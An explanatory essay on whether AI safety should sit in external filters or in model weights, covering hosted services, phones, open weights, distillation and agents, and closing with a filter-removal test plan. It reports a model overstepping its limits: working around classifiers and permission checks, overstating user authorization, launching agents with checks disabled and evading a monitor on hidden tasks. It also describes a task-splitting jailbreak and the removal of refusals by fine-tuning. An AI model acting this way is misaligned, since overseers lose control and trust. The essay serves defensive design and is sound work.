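A developer that runs its own model should usually keep the filter, because the developer can fix it quickly and users can't remove it. Safety trained into the model matters more when the model runs on someone else's hardware. An agent that takes actions needs both the filter and the safety training.

### A hosted service

A developer can keep much of a model's safety outside the weights, as Anthropic does with its newest models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, but organizations have to apply for Mythos. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable's classifiers block high-risk security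 work, such as writing exploits, and most biology research. Opus 4.8 then answers the blocked cybersecurity requests, and Opus 5 answers the biology ones.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 describes a probe that screens all traffic, as in Constitutional Classifiers++. The probe sends anything related to cybersecurity to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block it. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote a working exploit in 245 of 250 trials on Firefox's JavaScript engine. Fable 5.1 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's cyber tests, because Opus 4.8 answers in its place. The dangerous skill remains in Fable's weights, so this protection works only while Anthropic controls them.

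Keeping the safeguards outside the weights lets Anthropic offer the same model to security firms that do legitimate exploit work and to other customers. If it trained the model to refuse all exploit work, it would need different weights, or some kind of switch, for those firms.

The model's own training deals with more ordinary harms. Anthropic tested 5.1 without its production filters, using harmful prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages. Without a system prompt (the operator's instructions), the model gave harmless responses 94.7% of the time. With the claude.ai website's system prompt, the figure was 99.5%, and wrongful refusals rose only from 0% to 0.34%. That prompt therefore removed about nine tenths of the failures without a second model or retraining. A business that builds its own product on Claude doesn't automatically get that prompt, but it also can't remove Fable's classifiers.

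Filters are also quick to change. After the government's order in June 2026, Anthropic had a new cyber classifier ready in under three weeks. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it. In August, Anthropic reported that this had cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than 5.1 in early tests, although that figure includes correct blocks as well as mistaken ones. If these safeguards had been in the weights, each correction would have meant retraining the main model and checking that it hadn't lost other skills.

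Distillation would save little money for a service like this, because Anthropic estimates that a probe backed by a classifier adds only about 1% to compute. The probe also works while the model writes, so the user doesn't have to wait for a second model to check the finished answer.

Users can also notice and report a visible filter's false alarms. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a plan to make the model less effective at some work on frontier AI development without telling the user. It would have altered prompts, used steering vectors or applied light fine-tuning, affecting an estimated 0.03% of traffic. A researcher who got a poor answer couldn't have known whether a safeguard had caused it. Anthropic dropped the plan within 48 hours, and users now see when the system switches to Opus 4.8.

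Some attacks get past both a filter and a model's training. Testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1, and in ten sessions they split a hacking task into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Six of these sessions produced no working exploit, and the other four did only because a less capable model supplied the critical steps. Fable never received the whole plan, so there was little for its training or its filter to catch. The operator of a hosted service can look for such patterns across many conversations, and Anthropic keeps traffic from its most capable models for 30 days partly for this purpose. Developers can't do this when their model runs on other people's machines.

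### A phone without room for a second model

The case for removing the filter is strongest on a phone. Alfarra and colleagues found that their soft prompts add less than 1% to memory use and less than 10% to computation. A guard that reads the response roughly doubles both and delays the first word. They compressed all their models' weights to 4 bits, as a phone developer might, so their safety results already reflect one kind of compression.

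But a developer should check whether a smaller guard would fit before giving up on filters. Some guards are clearly too big for most phones, such as Shieldstral, the 3-billion-parameter guard in Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, which runs on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. The 435-million-parameter guard distilled from Llama Guard 3 is less than half the size of the one Alfarra and colleagues used, and it matched its much larger teacher on standard benchmarks. If it checked only the prompt, it would run once, before the answer began. It would miss harm that appears only in the answer, but a soft prompt might prevent some of that.

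Repairs are slow with either approach because the fix has to reach every phone, and some phones rarely update. A soft prompt is a small download, but the developer has to train a new one for each chat model and check that it hasn't damaged the model's other skills, whereas a new guard leaves the chat model unchanged. A phone could also store one soft prompt for children and another for adults and switch between them.

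Over-refusal may do more harm on a phone than on a server. Fable can pass a blocked request to another capable model, but an offline phone probably has only one model, so a wrongful refusal leaves the user without an answer. This is a reason to avoid training methods like the one that made a small Llama model refuse 85% of safe prompts.

The phone's owner may be able to remove either a guard or a soft prompt, so both mainly protect ordinary users from answers they didn't want. That may be enough for a model with 1 to 3 billion parameters, which probably can't give an attacker much help that isn't available elsewhere.

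### Openly released weights

Anyone who downloads a model can run it without its filter, and this takes no special skill. An open guard is still useful to businesses that want one. Shieldstral lets them write a policy as a plain question, such as whether a text promotes violence. It compares its scores for "yes" and "no" and returns a single number. A security tool and a mental health app can therefore use the same guard with different policies and thresholds, without retraining it. Mistral AI describes the scores as calibrated, but other guards' calibration has varied so much between datasets that each business should check it on its own traffic.

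Safety trained into a model is part of its weights, so it also protects people whose app developer never thought about safety. But further training can weaken it, even by accident. This happened when researchers fine-tuned one of Facebook's 2020 chatbots and a small Gemma model on ordinary text. Mixing in safety examples prevented most of the damage to the chatbot, so a developer that releases weights could also publish such examples and a safety test to run after fine-tuning.

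Deliberate removal is much harder to prevent. People regularly publish copies of open models with the refusals trained out, which is possible because refusal training usually leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Skills that training had only suppressed also came back quickly in the unlearning experiments. Developers should therefore try to keep truly dangerous skills out of the weights, although legitimate users would lose them too.

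A developer can't recall weights after releasing them. It can publish a safer version, but copies of the old one will remain in use. Businesses can also fine-tune away refusals that annoy their customers, and may remove useful refusals in the process. Before releasing weights, a developer should therefore ask how dangerous the model would be with no filter and few refusals. If Anthropic published Fable 5.1's weights and classifiers together, anyone could leave out the classifiers and have a model with the hacking skills of Mythos 5.1.

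### Copies made from a model's answers

Outsiders without access to a model's weights can copy some of its abilities by training their own model on its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* warns that illicitly distilled models lack necessary safeguards.

Someone who copies a model's abilities may not copy its safety. To copy its coding ability, for example, they will mostly collect answers about code, which contain few refusals and don't include the filter. But a copy isn't always less safe. Some of the models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 were easier to attack than before distillation, and others were harder.

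A filter or trained refusals can keep a model's most dangerous answers out of the data an outsider collects to copy it. For example, when Fable's classifiers block a question about hacking, the outsider gets an answer from Opus 4.8 instead and can't learn Fable's method from that answer. At launch, Fable 5 also had a classifier meant to detect distillation attempts and send them to Opus 4.8. These measures do less to prevent the copying of general skills such as coding, which can also be misused. The outsider also decides how much safety training the copy gets.

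How much this adds to the overall danger is less clear. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that policymakers should ask that question before they restrict AI models further. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to oppose distillation, because the copies compete with its products.

### An agent that takes actions

An agent is a model that can run code, send email or control a robot as well as write answers. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, argue that such systems need checks while they run, as robots do. In their design, one model proposes what to do, and a second model checks the proposal against a set of rules. The second model can block the proposal, request another or redirect the conversation. Developers can change the rules without retraining the first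 model.

The second model follows the whole interaction, because harm can build up over many steps that each look acceptable. For example, a mental health assistant could miss a risk of self-harm that emerges gradually. Ramnauth and colleagues used their design for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming students in schools. They don't offer absolute guarantees, partly because the second model can misread a situation. They also note that external filters are easy to update but can miss subtle harms, and that stacking many checks adds delay.

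A short delay matters little to an agent that works for an hour, especially if the filter checks only actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting files or sending money. Many of these checks can be simple rules that need almost no compute and take effect as soon as someone changes them. A false alarm can interrupt a long task, but the system can ask a person to approve the action instead of refusing it. A robot that is about to hit something has much less time, so training safety into its controller is more attractive. Even so, the best controller in the simulated trial failed far more often without its filter.

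An agent may also interfere with its own filter. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. Sometimes the model overstated what the user had authorized. In very rare cases, it started other agents with their permission checks turned off. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, though that rate could still mean almost 100 cases per million. The model seemed to be trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

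A monitor won't catch everything either. In one of Anthropic's tests of hidden side tasks, Mythos 5.1 completed the hidden task and evaded a monitor built on Opus 4.8 in about 14% of attempts when it reasoned first and 22% when it didn't.

These results strongly support using both layers. Developers should run an agent's filter where the agent has no permission to change it, and they should train the agent not to look for a way around it. If they use the filter during training, they should also penalize unsafe proposals, so that the agent doesn't learn to rely on the filter as the simulated robot did.

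### What to test before removing a filter

Suppose a developer has distilled its filter into a chat model and wants to turn the filter off. None of the published trials tested everything the developer would need to know. A good test would include these steps:

1. Keep whole families of attack and whole languages out of the student's training data. Then compare the student with the filtered system on those prompts, one prompt at a time.
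2. Report results for the worst combination of attack and language as well as the average.
3. Give attackers equal time against both systems, and let them adapt to each one.
4. Measure calibration. If the student produces a refusal score, compare it with labeled prompts. If not, sample several answers to each prompt to see how often the student changes its mind.
5. Measure over-refusal with harmless prompts on the same subjects and in the same languages.
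6. Use a judge unrelated to the filter, such as people or a guard from another model family.
7. Repeat the test after any fine-tuning or compression, since either can change a model's refusals.

Anthropic uses a method that would suit the third step. An attacking model gets 400 calls to the system under test. It can tell when it has been blocked, and it can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A program then checks whether the attack achieved its goal, such as encrypting a set of files, which reduces the need for a judge that might share the filter's blind spots. Anthropic used the method to compare models, each with its own safeguards, but a developer could run it on a filtered system and its distilled student.

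### A worked example

A company wants to show that its student gives harmful answers to fewer than 0.1% of harmful prompts. If the prompts are independent and the true rate is exactly 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures in n prompts is 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 2,995. The company therefore needs about 3,000 prompts without a failure to be 95% confident. If it sees one failure, it needs about 4,750 prompts in total, and if two, about 6,300.

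The company holds out four families of attack in three languages, which makes 12 groups, and tests 3,000 prompts in each. These are its made-up results:

| | Filtered system | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to all 36,000 prompts | 24 (0.07%) | 36 (0.10%) |
| Harmful answers to 3,000 encoded requests in Swahili | 2 (0.07%) | 29 (0.97%) |
| Harmful answers to the other 33,000 prompts | 22 (0.07%) | 7 (0.02%) |

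If both systems failed on the same 6 prompts, they agreed on whether to give a harmful answer for 99.9% of prompts. The student did better than the filtered system in the other 11 groups combined. But an attacker who discovers the student's weakness with encoded Swahili can expect a harmful answer after about 100 tries, compared with about 1,500 for the filtered system.

Requiring no failures would also reject good students. A student with a true failure rate of 0.01% in every group fails a tenth as often as the company allows, but it has only a 3% chance of getting through all 36,000 prompts without a failure. The company could instead test 7,760 prompts per group, about 93,000 in total, and allow up to three failures in each group. A group with a true rate of 0.1% or more would still have at most a 5% chance of passing, and the good student would pass in all 12 groups about 91% of the time.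 The prompts also have to differ substantially, because thousands of rewordings of the same 50 jailbreaks would reveal much less.

Suppose the filtered system wrongly refuses 1% of harmless requests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2%, the company would need to test each system on about 2,300 harmless prompts.

The adaptive attack needs fewer trials, but each one takes more work. If attackers succeed on 3 of 50 tasks against the filtered system and 11 of 50 against the student, a difference at least that large would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. The company should then keep the filter, even if the student passed every other part of the test.

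It could also train the student on encoded requests in Swahili and test it again. Those requests would no longer be held out, so the next test would need attacks and languages the student hadn't seen.
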